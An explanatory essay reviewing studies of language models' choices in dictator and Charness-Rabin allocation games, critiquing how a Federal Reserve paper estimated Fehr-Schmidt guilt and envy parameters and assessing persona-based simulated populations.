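Dictator gifts should be a better guide to the guilt parameter β than ultimatum offers, which also reflect fear of rejection. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, fitted both Fehr-Schmidt parameters to the dictator choices of nine models and concluded that eight of them dislike inequality more than people typically do. The data support the weaker claim that eight of the nine had a guilt parameter above 0.5 under one wording of the task. The paper reports guilt values from 1.5 to 3.7 for those eight, but the models' choices are not enough to determine these values.

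### Ten models in three roles

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. The models were Mistral v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 (two of them trained for step-by-step reasoning), Google's Gemma 3, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The two Llamas are much larger than the others, which have between 7 and 27 billion parameters.

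The game differs from the standard dictator game because the recipient can reject the offer, and the dictator then keeps the whole pot. In theory, the option to reject changes nothing. A recipient who rejects a share ends up with nothing while the dictator has everything, so even a very envious recipient does better by accepting. A selfish dictator should still offer zero, since rejection can't cost her money.

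The word "reject" makes the task resemble an ultimatum game, and some models justified their offers as if they were playing one. Phi 4's stated reason for offering 40 percent was that people commonly accept offers of around 40 to 50 percent. Gemma 3's stated reason for a minimal offer was that the recipient would probably rather accept something than get nothing. Neither reason matters when the dictator keeps the full pot after a rejection. Some of the generosity in these data may therefore be an attempt to avoid rejection, a motive the dictator game is supposed to exclude.

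Cook and colleagues used three prompts. In the first-person prompt, the model divides the pot with the user. The third-person prompt describes a bargaining game between Player A and Player B and tells the model it is Player A. The advisor prompt describes the same game and asks the model to help Player A choose. For prompts that did not ask for a reason, the table gives the average offers implied by their regressions, which use 120 answers per model. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

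| Model | Advising Player A | First person | Playing Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
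| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Scout and the two Mistral Small models recommend giving almost nothing as advisors but give about half when they are Player A. Cook and colleagues attribute this difference to the role, but the advisor prompt also includes a reminder that Player A wants the highest possible number of points, while the other two prompts include no goal. The difference could come from the role, the stated goal or both. Adding the same reminder to the prompt that makes the model Player A would separate the two effects.

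The advisor column also gives reason to doubt that an offer of half always reflects a taste for fairness. When a client's only stated aim was to get as many points as possible, Mistral v0.3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 still recommended giving away about half of the pot. This advice may put fairness above the client's aim, but it may also result from a misreading of the rules or a default answer of half.

The user is the recipient in the first-person prompt, and both Mistral Small models gave the user much less than they gave Player B, so a desire to please the user doesn't explain the pattern well either. Only the third-person prompt calls the task a bargaining game, which may be enough to elicit the usual bargaining answer.

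For comparison, Cook and colleagues ran the pie game, in which Player A divides the pot into two accounts and Player B takes whichever one she likes. Both a selfish and a fair-minded Player A should divide it equally, the selfish one because Player B will take the larger account. All the models they tested in this game offered close to half, though Mistral Small 3.1 averaged 60 percent as an advisor. Gemma 3 chose about half in the pie game and zero in the dictator game, so its answers depend on the rules. If a model chooses half in both games, the pie game can't show whether it understood the rules or splits equally by default.

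### The likelihood

Cook and colleagues write α for the penalty on keeping more than half and β for the penalty on giving more than half. Fehr and Schmidt use the letters the other way round. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, with the pot set to 1 and x as the share offered, the utility is

U(x) = (1 − x) − β·max(1 − 2x, 0) − α·max(2x − 1, 0)

The guilt parameter β matters only for offers below half, and the envy parameter α only for offers above half. Cook and colleagues round each offer to one of eleven shares, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then fit β, α and τ by maximum likelihood, using the softmax rule for choice noise. They report the parameters as natural logarithms, so a published 0.596 means e^0.596, or 1.81. The next table converts them back, and its last column gives the other guilt values that fit the same offers equally well, as derived below.

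| Model | Guilt β | Envy α | Noise τ | Guilt values with the same fit, if envy is at least 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.49 or more |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 0.87 or more |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.90 or more |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 or more |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 or more |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 0.75 or more |
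| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 0.70 or more |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 or more |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 or less |

Mistral v0.3 shows how the parameters turn into offers. Its utility is highest at an even split. Offering 40 percent instead lowers utility by 0.1 × (2 × 1.81 − 1), or 0.26. Dividing by the noise of 0.34 gives about 0.78, so an offer of 40 percent is e^(−0.78), or 0.46, times as likely as an offer of half. Each further step down multiplies the probability by 0.46 again. On the other side, each step up lowers utility by 0.1 × (1 + 2 × 1.66), or 0.43, and multiplies the probability by 0.28. Scaling the eleven numbers so that they add up to 1 gives these probabilities:

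| Offer | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 21% | 45% | 13% | 3% | 1% |

The average of this distribution is 46 percent, close to the 49 percent that Mistral v0.3 offered as Player A. But the fitted model gives the even split a probability below one half, despite a guilt parameter five or six times the human average. The noise term of 0.34 is about a third of the pot. It is larger than the utility lost by offering 40 percent instead of half, though smaller than the loss from offering 60 percent. Cook and colleagues nevertheless describe the noise as quite small and take this as evidence that the Fehr-Schmidt formula explains the offers well.

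### Why the data show only that guilt exceeds 0.5

Each dollar a dictator gives while ahead costs her one dollar and narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2β to her. Without noise, dictators with β values of 0.51 and 5 would therefore both give exactly half, so an even split would show only that β is above 0.5.

The noise term appears to allow a more precise estimate, since a model with more guilt should offer 40 percent less often. But the frequency of such offers depends on guilt and noise together. Rewriting the utility in terms of the distance from an even split makes this plain:

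U(x) = 0.5 − (2β − 1)·(0.5 − x) for offers up to half

U(x) = 0.5 − (1 + 2α)·(x − 0.5) for offers above half

The softmax rule divides these utilities by τ, so the probabilities depend only on two ratios, (2β − 1)/τ and (1 + 2α)/τ. Two ratios cannot determine three parameters. For any other value of τ, there is a β and an α that leave both ratios, and so all eleven probabilities, unchanged. For Mistral v0.3 the ratios are about 7.8 and 12.8, which gives these equivalent sets:

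| Noise τ | Guilt β | Envy α | Probability of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 45% |
| 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 45% |
| 0.34 (published) | 1.81 | 1.66 | 45% |
| 1.00 | 4.40 | 5.90 | 45% |

More answers to the same question would not help distinguish the rows, because any given set of offers has the same probability under every row. Varying the size of the pot wouldn't help either, because the formula uses shares of the pot.

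The use of logarithms prevents α, the envy parameter, from being negative. Under that restriction, the smallest possible τ for Mistral v0.3 is 0.078, which makes its lowest possible β 0.80. The last column of the parameter table shows the same calculation for every model. However, human estimates of α are often negative. Without the restriction, β can be anything above 0.5 for the first eight models and anything below 0.5 for Maverick.

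The published standard errors are misleadingly small for most models. For Mistral v0.3, the standard error of log guilt is 0.051, or about 5 percent of the guilt estimate. The likelihood is the same for every row above, so this precision must come from the numerical search for a maximum, such as its starting values or stopping point, and not from the offers. A common starting point would also explain why all nine noise estimates fall between 0.25 and 0.38, though this is a conjecture. Scout's standard error is much larger, at 0.879, which implies a guilt range of about 0.5 to 14.

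The envy estimates are even weaker. A dictator can always avoid ending up with less than the recipient, so any offer above half is a mistake if α is positive. The fitted α only describes how quickly these mistakes become rarer as the offer rises. OLMo 2 has the lowest α and the highest β in the table because its offers lean slightly above half and seldom fall below it.

### One prompt at a time

The estimates also seem to describe each model in only one role. The parameters of Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average offer of 43 percent, which is close to the 44 percent it offered as Player A but far from the 16 percent it offered in the first person and the 1 percent it recommended as an advisor. The averages implied for the other models with a β above 0.5 are also close to their offers as Player A. Maverick's parameters imply an average of 21 percent, which matches its first-person offers.

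The choice of prompt can move a model across the 0.5 threshold for β. A dictator with a β of exactly 0.5 is indifferent among all offers from zero to half, and would average 25 percent when choosing among them at random. Mistral Small 3.1 averaged only 16 percent with the first-person prompt, so the likelihood there must be highest at a β below 0.5, whatever the noise. Eight of nine models therefore have a β above 0.5 with the third-person prompt, but Mistral Small 3.1 would be an exception with the first-person one.

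A fitted curve of this kind also has a single peak, but Cook and colleagues report that the Llama 4 models alternate between offers near zero and offers near half. For Maverick, the estimates predict a gentle decline from 24 percent of offers at zero to 10 percent at half, with most of the rest in between. This does not reproduce the two clusters. A mixture of two types of answer would describe such a model better than one β and a noise term.

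### What a guilt parameter above 1 would mean

Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values of β of 1 or more because a person with such a β would destroy her own money to reduce her lead over the other player. With a β of 1.81, having $60 while the other player has $40 is worth 60 − 1.81 × 20, or about $24. Having $40 each is worth $40, so she would throw away $20 even though nobody else would receive it. She would even prefer both players getting nothing (a utility of 0) to keeping $100 while the other gets nothing (a utility of −81).

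All eight models with a published β above 0.5 also have a published β above 1, so they should make choices like these. But the dictator game doesn't let models destroy money, so the data don't test this prediction. A β of 0.80 fits Mistral v0.3's offers just as well as the published value but predicts the opposite choice, because $60 against $40 is then worth $44 to the model. Asking the model to choose between the two outcomes would rule out either the published β or 0.80.

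### Gemma 3 and answers that never vary

Gemma 3 offered zero every time, so the likelihood has no peak and Cook and colleagues could not fit parameters to it. They suspect that Gemma 3 has very little aversion to inequality. In the linear model, an offer of zero shows only that β is below 0.5. A person with the average human β of about 0.3 would also keep everything, so Gemma 3's offers are consistent with average human guilt as well as with pure selfishness. The offers also do not show that Gemma has become more selfish since Gemma-7B, because the β of 0.542 reported for that model came from ultimatum offers and a formula that does not measure guilt.

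### The human benchmark

Cook and colleagues compare the models with human values of 0.42 for their α (log −0.86) and 0.49 for their β (log −0.71). They cite Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), an earlier and smaller version of the meta-analysis of 289 estimates. The α value matches that version's average envy parameter of 0.425 (log −0.86), but the β value is higher than its average guilt parameter of 0.291 (log −1.23).

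The benchmark therefore has the envy and guilt labels swapped. Cook and colleagues compare the models' guilt with the first human value, 0.42, which is envy. The second value, 0.49, is not the average guilt in either version of the meta-analysis. With the labels corrected, the human figure for guilt falls from 0.42 to 0.29, which makes the difference look larger.

Even with the right labels, the human and model estimates come from different kinds of evidence. In 26 of the 42 studies that Nunnari and Pozzi later collected, researchers estimated guilt from small dictator choices in which equality reduced the total payoff. These choices can identify β because they show how much money a person will give up for equality. Some designs also limit the estimate, such as the games that Blanco and two colleagues used in 2011, which cannot produce a β above 1. The highest of the 144 human estimates is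 0.97, while the method used for the models has no upper limit. Cook and colleagues' claim to find more inequality aversion than Ross and colleagues did has the same weakness, because the formula in the Ross study, one minus the share offered, cannot exceed 1 either.

A fair comparison would fit the same likelihood to human offers in the same game, but the raw offers give some indication of the result. A meta-analysis by Christoph Engel found that people give about 28 percent on average in dictator games, and most of the models gave much more as Player A. Maverick's first-person average of 20 percent is closer to the human figure than the offers near half are, although its fitted β makes it look unusually indifferent to inequality.

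Payment also affects the comparison with people, because the models' money was hypothetical. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) found, in an online experiment with 1,195 people, that hypothetical choices clustered more around the equal split than choices about a real £1. A replication with £5 and 308 people found the same. Unpaid people would therefore be a better control group for chat models, and their choices might be somewhat closer to the models' choices.

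### Fairness or a focal number

Half is also a focal point, a number so prominent that a chooser can settle on it without weighing the payoffs. An ordinary dictator game can't distinguish this from fairness, because giving half makes the payoffs equal. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, separated the two by multiplying the donations. If every dollar given becomes three, a dictator who gives away $50 of $100 keeps $50 and the recipient gets $150, so giving half no longer produces equal payoffs.

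The table shows how much of $100 three kinds of chooser would give if donations were multiplied by m. The inequality-averse chooser has a β of 0.8. The altruist maximizes a weighted average with a payoff weight b of 0.6, so she gives everything or nothing.

| Multiplier m | Focal point | Inequality-averse, β = 0.8 | Altruist, b = 0.6 | β above which giving pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $50 | $25 | $100 | 0.25 |
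| 1 | $50 | $50 | $0 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | $50 | $67 | $0 | 0.67 |

Dodivers and Rafai concluded that ChatGPT-3.5's tendency to give half reflects a focal point and should not count as fairness. For ChatGPT-4o, altruism explained the decisions better than inequality aversion did. Fitting only the Fehr-Schmidt formula can therefore produce a high guilt parameter for a model whose choices give weight to the recipient's payoff regardless of who is ahead.

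The result for ChatGPT-3.5 seems inconsistent with the budget-set experiment of Chen and colleagues, where GPT-3.5 gave much more when the exchange rate favored the recipient. Both results could be explained if the model follows the prominent numbers in the prompt. Chen and colleagues stated two exchange rates, and the model divided its points roughly in proportion to them. A dictator prompt contains only one sum, so the obvious answer is half of it.

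Varying the multiplier m would also solve the identification problem in the Federal Reserve estimates. A dictator who is ahead gains from giving when β is above 1/(1 + m), as in the last column. A researcher could therefore lower m until the model stops giving and calculate β from the value of m at that point, regardless of noise. At m = 0 a gift destroys money, so only a β above 1 would justify it. Cook and colleagues kept m at 1 throughout, so any of their models that offered half may have done so because an equal split is a focal point. This explanation is most plausible for Mistral v0.3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2, which answered half in every role.

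### Telling the same game as another story

Cook and colleagues next disguised the dictator game by changing its setting but keeping its payoffs. In one version, the user has yen left over from a trip and can exchange them at the full rate. A friend or acquaintance wants to buy them, and the user asks what discount to offer. If the buyer refuses, the user exchanges the yen as planned, so any discount is a gift. In another, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent but loses nothing if the tenant leaves. In a third, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position worth its full market price.

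Most offers fell. The table compares five models, again without a request for reasons:

| Model | Playing Player A | Discount on yen for an acquaintance | Rent reduction (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 54% | 39% | 22% and 6% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44% | 16% | 23% and 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 47% | 13% | 26% and 28% |
| Phi 4 | 45% | 53% | 16% and 6% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% and 12% |

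Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the yen and trader versions. Most of these models therefore don't apply one fixed guilt parameter to every problem with the same payoffs. Phi 4 was an exception and still recommended giving up about half the value of the yen. Gemma 3 changed in the other direction, becoming more generous when the task involved rent.

Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguises work partly by increasing social distance, which makes people less generous in experiments. The yen task allows a test of this because one version names a best friend and the other an acquaintance. Offers in the two versions differed by about two percentage points or less, and neither version reliably drew higher offers. Based on the models' written reasoning, Cook and colleagues also suggest that the disguise stops a model from recalling published research on dictator and ultimatum games. That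 explanation fits the results better, but so does the business convention that landlords and traders don't normally hand over money for nothing. People might also give less in these settings, and telling whether the models are more sensitive to the story than people are would require human answers to the same prompts.

One of the rent prompts also changes the question to a forecast of someone else's behaviour, since a tenant asks how large a reduction the landlord will probably offer. Asking for reasons could matter too, as it reduced OLMo 2's discount on the yen from 39 to about 17 percent.

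### Neutral changes of wording

Changing the story may change the appropriate answer. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) instead kept the ordinary dictator game and wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction. They gave these to eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and repeated each version ten times at a sampling temperature of 1. They also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), the amount and the unit. Each model answered freely and then converted its answer into numbers.

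Most models typically split the money evenly under nearly all of these conditions. The recipient could not reject the split here, so the unusual rejection rule in the Federal Reserve study cannot be the only reason for the offers of half in that study. When models departed from half, they mostly gave more. Grok 3 mini, Gemini and Llama 3 often gave away most of the money, while Qwen 2.5 tended to keep it. The linear Fehr-Schmidt model can explain a gift of more than half only as a mistake or by a strongly negative envy parameter, so fitting it to these data would probably inflate the noise term.

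The models differed greatly in stability. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku gave close to half in every condition. Gemini's answers changed sharply with small differences in the instruction, and it was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". A short system prompt such as "You are an assistant" had little effect on most models. The long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, but Claude's did not. An estimate for Gemini based on one wording could therefore be quite wrong for another, and researchers need to test several wordings to know whether any model is stable.

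### Personas and control vectors

Cook and colleagues also tried to change the models' offers by giving them personas while keeping the game the same. They drew 60 personas from NVIDIA's collection of fictional Americans, each with a described age, job, education, home town and temperament. With about 25,000 answers per model, differences between the personas explained 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and less than 6 percent for each of the other six models in the comparison.

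Gemma 3 offered zero every time until it was given a persona. Moving the persona description between the system prompt and the user's message changed its offers by about 18 percentage points. In the other models, personas mostly changed the explanations rather than the offers. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, as an accountant named Kathleen, offered 45 percent and cited balance and professional values as its reasons.

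Control vectors had a stronger effect. Cook and colleagues gave a model pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" versus "fair and equitable agent". They recorded the model's activations for both prompts and took the difference as a direction from fairness to self-interest. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model played the dictator game. This method requires open weights because it involves reading and changing the model's activations.

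Pushing the models towards self-interest moved their offers towards zero, and pushing them the other way moved offers towards half. Even Gemma 3 made equal offers at extreme settings. The direction came from prompts about the currency trader, so its effect carried over to another version of the game. It had only a slight effect in the trader task itself, probably because offers there were already near zero.

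The experiment is good evidence that something inside the models connects words about fairness with the size of the offer, but not that the models contain a quantity corresponding to β. Cook and colleagues did not refit the parameters at each setting, and refitting them from the same game would have had the same problem with noise. When they removed the randomness from the models' answers, the response to the strength of the push was also so uneven that they smoothed the curves to make them readable.

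## Charness-Rabin choices, and populations of models built from personas

When a dictator divides a fixed sum equally, the choice shows only that the guilt parameter β is above 0.5. Charness and Rabin got around this limit by offering menus of two outcomes and varying the payoffs, often including the total, between menus. Since 2023, researchers have given such menus to chat models, some to see what the models choose and others to build simulated populations by assigning each copy of a model a persona.

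### Which weights favour which option

Suppose the chooser can have 600 points while the other player gets 400, or 300 points while the other player gets 700. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, use this menu as their example. In the Charness-Rabin model, the first option is worth 600 − 200ρ because the chooser is ahead, and the second is worth 300 + 400σ because she is behind. She prefers the second if

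2ρ + 4σ > 3

A selfish chooser (ρ = σ = 0) takes the 600, and so does anyone who dislikes inequality, since the gap is 200 points in the first option and 400 in the second. Someone who cares only about the total is indifferent, because both options add up to 1,000. To prefer the second, a chooser would need weights of about ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.4, and a σ that high means a great deal of concern for a richer player. Almost everyone should therefore choose the 600, so we can learn little about either weight from the choice.

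Charness and Rabin used more informative menus. They ran seven dictator games with real money in Barcelona and Berkeley in 1998 and 1999, and collected 232 choices. Two of the games had the same menu, so the table combines them. Each option lists the chooser's points first, then the other player's.

| First option | Second option | Second is better if | People choosing the second | Share implied by the fitted weights |
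|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 400 | 400 / 750 | σ > 0 | 69% | 48% |
| 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | σ > 0.07 | 49% | 40% |
| 200 / 800 | 0 / 0 | σ < −0.33 | 0% | 6% |
| 600 / 300 | 500 / 700 | 3ρ + 2σ > 1 | 33% | 58% |
| 700 / 200 | 600 / 600 | ρ > 0.2 | 73% | 83% |
| 800 / 0 | 400 / 400 | ρ > 0.5 | 22% | 30% |

About half of the subjects gave up 25 points so that the other player could have 350 more, even though this left them with less than the other player. Fehr-Schmidt utility with a positive envy parameter α rules this out. But 31 percent turned down the extra 350 points for the other player when accepting them would not have changed their own payoff. Judging by the last two rows, roughly half of people seem to have a ρ between 0.2 and 0.5, although different subjects made the two choices and the groups were small.

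The last column comes from the weights that Charness and Rabin estimated with a logit. They pooled 903 choices, most of them from games in which the other player had moved first, and found ρ = 0.423 and σ = −0.014, with choice noise equivalent to a τ of about 71 points. The average subject cared a good deal about a poorer player and hardly at all about a richer one. The weight when ahead (ρ) is somewhat higher than the meta-analysis average of 0.33, and the weight when behind (σ) is much less negative than the meta-analysis average of −0.47. Using one pair of weights for everyone fits the choices only roughly, and it gets the fourth menu wrong, where most people kept the 600.

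The games with two movers also measured reciprocity. In some of them, the first player could take 550 points each or let the second player choose between 400 each and a more generous split, with 375 for the second player and 750 for the first. After the first player turned down the equal 550s, only 7 percent of second players in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley chose the generous split, compared with 48 and 50 percent when there was no first move. When the first player had instead done the second a favour, the share was 38 or 39 percent, still lower than with no first move. People withdrew their generosity after selfish behaviour but did not reward kindness. When Charness and Rabin added a reciprocity term to their model, the weight on the other player's payoff fell by about 0.11 after misbehaviour.

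### What models chose without a persona

Horton wrote the first draft of his paper in 2023, using versions of GPT-3 that are now obsolete. He argued that economists could use a language model as they use *Homo economicus*, the rational, self-interested person of their theories, by giving it preferences and a situation and observing what it does. He called a model used this way *Homo silicus*. The February 2026 revision repeats the dictator games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model, asking each question 100 times at a sampling temperature of 1. Newer models have since replaced these too, so the results are best treated as historical.

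Without a persona, the four models chose quite differently from the human subjects. Llama tended to favour its own payoff, while the other three tended to favour the larger total. Each model was consistent in its choices. Horton and colleagues point out that the 2002 experiment was almost certainly in the training data of all four. If so, training on the published results was not enough to make the models reproduce them.

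Leng and Yuan (2023) used a much larger set of menus in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* In the October 2024 version, each payoff is 0, 200, 400 or 600 points, which allows 240 ordered pairs of different outcomes. They presented every pair five times, at a temperature of 0.2, to each of eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four versions of Meta's Llama and two models from Mistral.

They did not estimate ρ and σ. Their regression explains each choice with four variables, which record whether the first option is better, worse or equal in the model's own payoff, its advantage over the other player, equality and the total payoff. A model that always took the larger payoff for itself would have a self-interest coefficient of about 1 and coefficients near 0 on the other three. The variables record only the direction of each difference, so a sacrifice of 200 points counts the same as a sacrifice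 of 600. The coefficients therefore cannot be converted to the common scale, although the underlying choices could be refitted.

Most models had a self-interest coefficient below 1 and, except for the older Llama 2 13B, a moderate weight on the total. Competition was close to 0 for most models, and aversion to differences was strong (about 0.4 to 0.5) only in a few, such as Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. More capable models were less self-interested in the GPT and Mistral families but more self-interested in the Llama family. Leng and Yuan suggest that the companies' training methods reward different things. They did not test this, though a later journal version, *SUVA*, reports that further training can systematically reshape a model's social preferences.

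One published answer shows why the choices are a better guide than the stated reasons. The model could take 400 points for itself and give 200 to the other player, or take 200 and give 600. It chose the second and explained that this was closer to equity. The gap between the players is twice as large in that option, but the total is higher, at 800 points rather than 600.

### Reciprocity in the models

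To test reciprocity, Leng and Yuan told each model that the other player had earlier helped or harmed it, and compared how often it then chose the option better for that player. Seven of the eight models helped more after being helped. The two GPT models reacted most strongly. For the Llama models and Mixtral, the difference was up to 20 percentage points, and for Mistral 7B it was too small to detect.

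Charness and Rabin's data allow a rough comparison with people. When choosing between 400/400 and 375/750, people in Barcelona were generous 31 percentage points more often after a favour than after selfish behaviour, and people in Berkeley 21 points more often. The Llama models and Mixtral were not far from these figures, though the menus differ. The measure combines rewarding kindness with punishing selfishness, and nearly all of the human effect came from punishing selfishness. Leng and Yuan would need a neutral condition, with no earlier move, to show whether the same is true of the models.

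Leng and Yuan found that several models reacted about as strongly when the other player had helped or harmed a third party as when that player had helped or harmed the model itself. This probably differs from people, who usually care more about what others do to them, according to earlier research the paper cites.

Whether a model reciprocates may also depend on the task. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and model agents made risky choices first alone and then with a partner. Both moved towards their partner's level of risk, but only the people showed detectable reciprocity. This does not contradict Leng and Yuan's result, since the task did not involve dividing money.

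### Fitting a mixture of personas

Horton and colleagues next gave each model three one-sentence personas. The first cared only about its own payoff, the second only about fairness between the players, and the third only about the players' total payoff. The models followed these instructions almost perfectly. The main exceptions were DeepSeek and Llama, which chose 200 for themselves and 800 for the other player over zero for both, even with the fairness persona.

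A population of these three types can be fitted to human data. For each menu, the predicted share choosing the first option is a weighted average of how often each persona chooses it. The fitted weights are nonnegative, add up to 1 and minimize the squared distance from the human shares. For GPT-4o, the best weights were 0.53 for the selfish persona, 0.10 for fairness and 0.37 for total. The table applies these weights to personas that obey their instructions perfectly.

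| Menu | Selfish | Fairness | Total | Mixture choosing the first option | People choosing the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400/400 or 375/750 | first | first | second | 63% | 52% |
| 600/300 or 500/700 | first | second | second | 53% | 67% |
| 700/200 or 600/600 | first | second | second | 53% | 27% |
| 200/800 or 0/0 | first | second | first | 90% | 100% |
| 800/0 or 400/400 | first | second | second (tie) | 53% | 78% |
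| 400/400 or 400/750 | second (tie) | first | second | 10% | 31% |

GPT-4o broke the tie in the fifth row this way, but how it would break the tie in the last row is an assumption. Horton and colleagues print 0.68 as the human share for the last menu, which looks like the share for the other option. The error probably did not affect the fit, because weights calculated from the table with the correct 31 percent are almost identical to the published ones.

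The mixture predicts the same 53 percent for three menus where the human shares were 67, 27 and 78 percent. Each persona is an extreme type that ignores the size of the sacrifice. A person with ρ = 0.4 would give up 100 points to turn 700/200 into 600/600, but would not give up 400 to turn 800/0 into 400/400. No mixture of the three personas can include such people, who appear to be common in the human data. Adding personas with moderate preferences, such as "you care about yourself, but also about people who have less", might fix this if the models applied them consistently.

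Horton and colleagues then tested the mixtures on Charness and Rabin's games with two movers, which were not used in the fitting. They drew 100 personas for each model according to its mixture weights and had them play both roles. Averaged over the models, the mean squared error was 0.094 for the mixtures and 0.182 for the same models without personas. This corresponds to a root mean squared error of about 31 percentage points with personas and about 43 without.

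That is a clear improvement on a poor baseline, but an error of 31 points is still large. In the 20 two-mover games in the 2002 paper, guessing 50 percent for every choice would give a mean squared error of about 0.08. If the test covered all 20 games, the mixtures did slightly worse than this guess. Their advantage over the unprompted models may then come more from averaging over types, which avoids predictions near 0 or 100 percent, than from predicting which option people prefer in a particular game.

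### Why irrelevant personas make a good control

A good fit to the original menus is weak evidence, because enough personas can fit almost any result. One persona that always picks the first option and another that always picks the second could reproduce the 52/48 result with weights of 0.52 and 0.48, but they would predict the same split for every other menu.

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, try to rule out this kind of success. They give a made-up example in which people give $6 to $9 in a $20 dictator game. A persona told to pick a random number between 6 and 9 matches these gifts, but its instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. A persona told that it is self-interested but fair might also match them, and its instruction still applies to the smaller sum. Both personas would pass a test on held-back gifts from the $20 game, so telling them apart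 requires testing on a different game.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Write a set of candidate personas based on a theory of what drives behaviour in this kind of game.
2. Find the mixture of personas, or the numbers within the prompts, that best reproduces human choices in one game.
3. Check the result, without refitting, against human choices in related games with different rules.

This work applies the persona approach to strategic reasoning rather than giving. In the 11–20 game, each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. A player who expects others to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The theory-based personas describe people who carry this reasoning through different numbers of steps. The irrelevant personas were historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types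 and agents told to pick particular numbers. All the personas ran on GPT-4o.

Some mixtures of irrelevant personas matched the human choices in one version of the game but failed in others. In four new games with different number ranges, the theory-based mixture reduced prediction error by 53 to 73 percent compared with GPT-4o without a persona, while the irrelevant mixtures often had as much error as that baseline or more. All the mixtures used the same model and were fitted to the same human data, so the content of the personas probably explains the difference.

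A larger test reduces the worry that the researchers chose games that suited their method. Manning and Horton defined 883,320 possible games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the mixture gave the actions people took 1.54 times the probability that the unprompted model gave them. The mixture also beat a game-theoretic equilibrium by a factor of 1.38 and a standard model of limited strategic reasoning by a factor of 1.48.

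This is much stronger evidence for the method than the result for the two-mover games, but it concerns how far ahead people think. None of these studies tested whether a mixture of generous and selfish personas would predict giving equally well across a large random sample of allocation games.

### Identities instead of preferences

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) gave models a different kind of persona, a random combination of age, gender, education, marital status, race, income, occupation and similar facts, plus a Myers-Briggs type. The personas did not include how the person felt about sharing. Ma tested ten open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3 families, along with GPT-4o.

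In this version of the dictator game, both players start with the same amount and the dictator receives an extra $10 to $100, so passing on half of it makes the players equal. In some rounds, the dictator can also take money from the other player. Ma varied whether the two were strangers or friends, and kept only the answers in which the model had calculated the payoffs correctly. That left 96 percent of answers from Llama 3.1 70B but only 5 percent from Qwen 2.5 7B, so the results for the weakest models come from an unusual subset of their answers.

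Most models gave either nothing or half, whatever persona they were assigned. People favour these amounts too. In Christoph Engel's meta-analysis, which Ma uses as the benchmark, 36 percent of people gave nothing, 17 percent gave half and 5 percent gave everything. But about 42 percent gave some other amount, which most models rarely did. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to the human distribution.

The personal details also had erratic effects. Higher household income went with larger gifts in the Gemma and Llama models but smaller ones in the Phi and Qwen models. GPT-4o did not match the direction found in human studies for any of the demographic traits, and personality type made no significant difference to its gifts. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 405B matched the human pattern for personality. Ma concludes that giving a model a human-like identity does not make it behave like a human.

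The human benchmark is imperfect because Engel's figures come from many experimental designs and Ma's personas combine traits at random, not in the proportions of a real population. More basically, demographic traits predict little about human giving, as in Chen and colleagues' American sample. To reproduce the human spread, a model would have to give different amounts when playing people with the same description, and a demographic persona contains no instruction to do that.

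### Two different questions

Ma's result is compatible with the success of the theory-based personas, because a model can be good at acting on preferences it is given and bad at inferring them from a description of a person. Horton and colleagues told the model what to care about and tested whether it could act accordingly, whereas Ma told the model who it was and left it to infer what such a person would care about.

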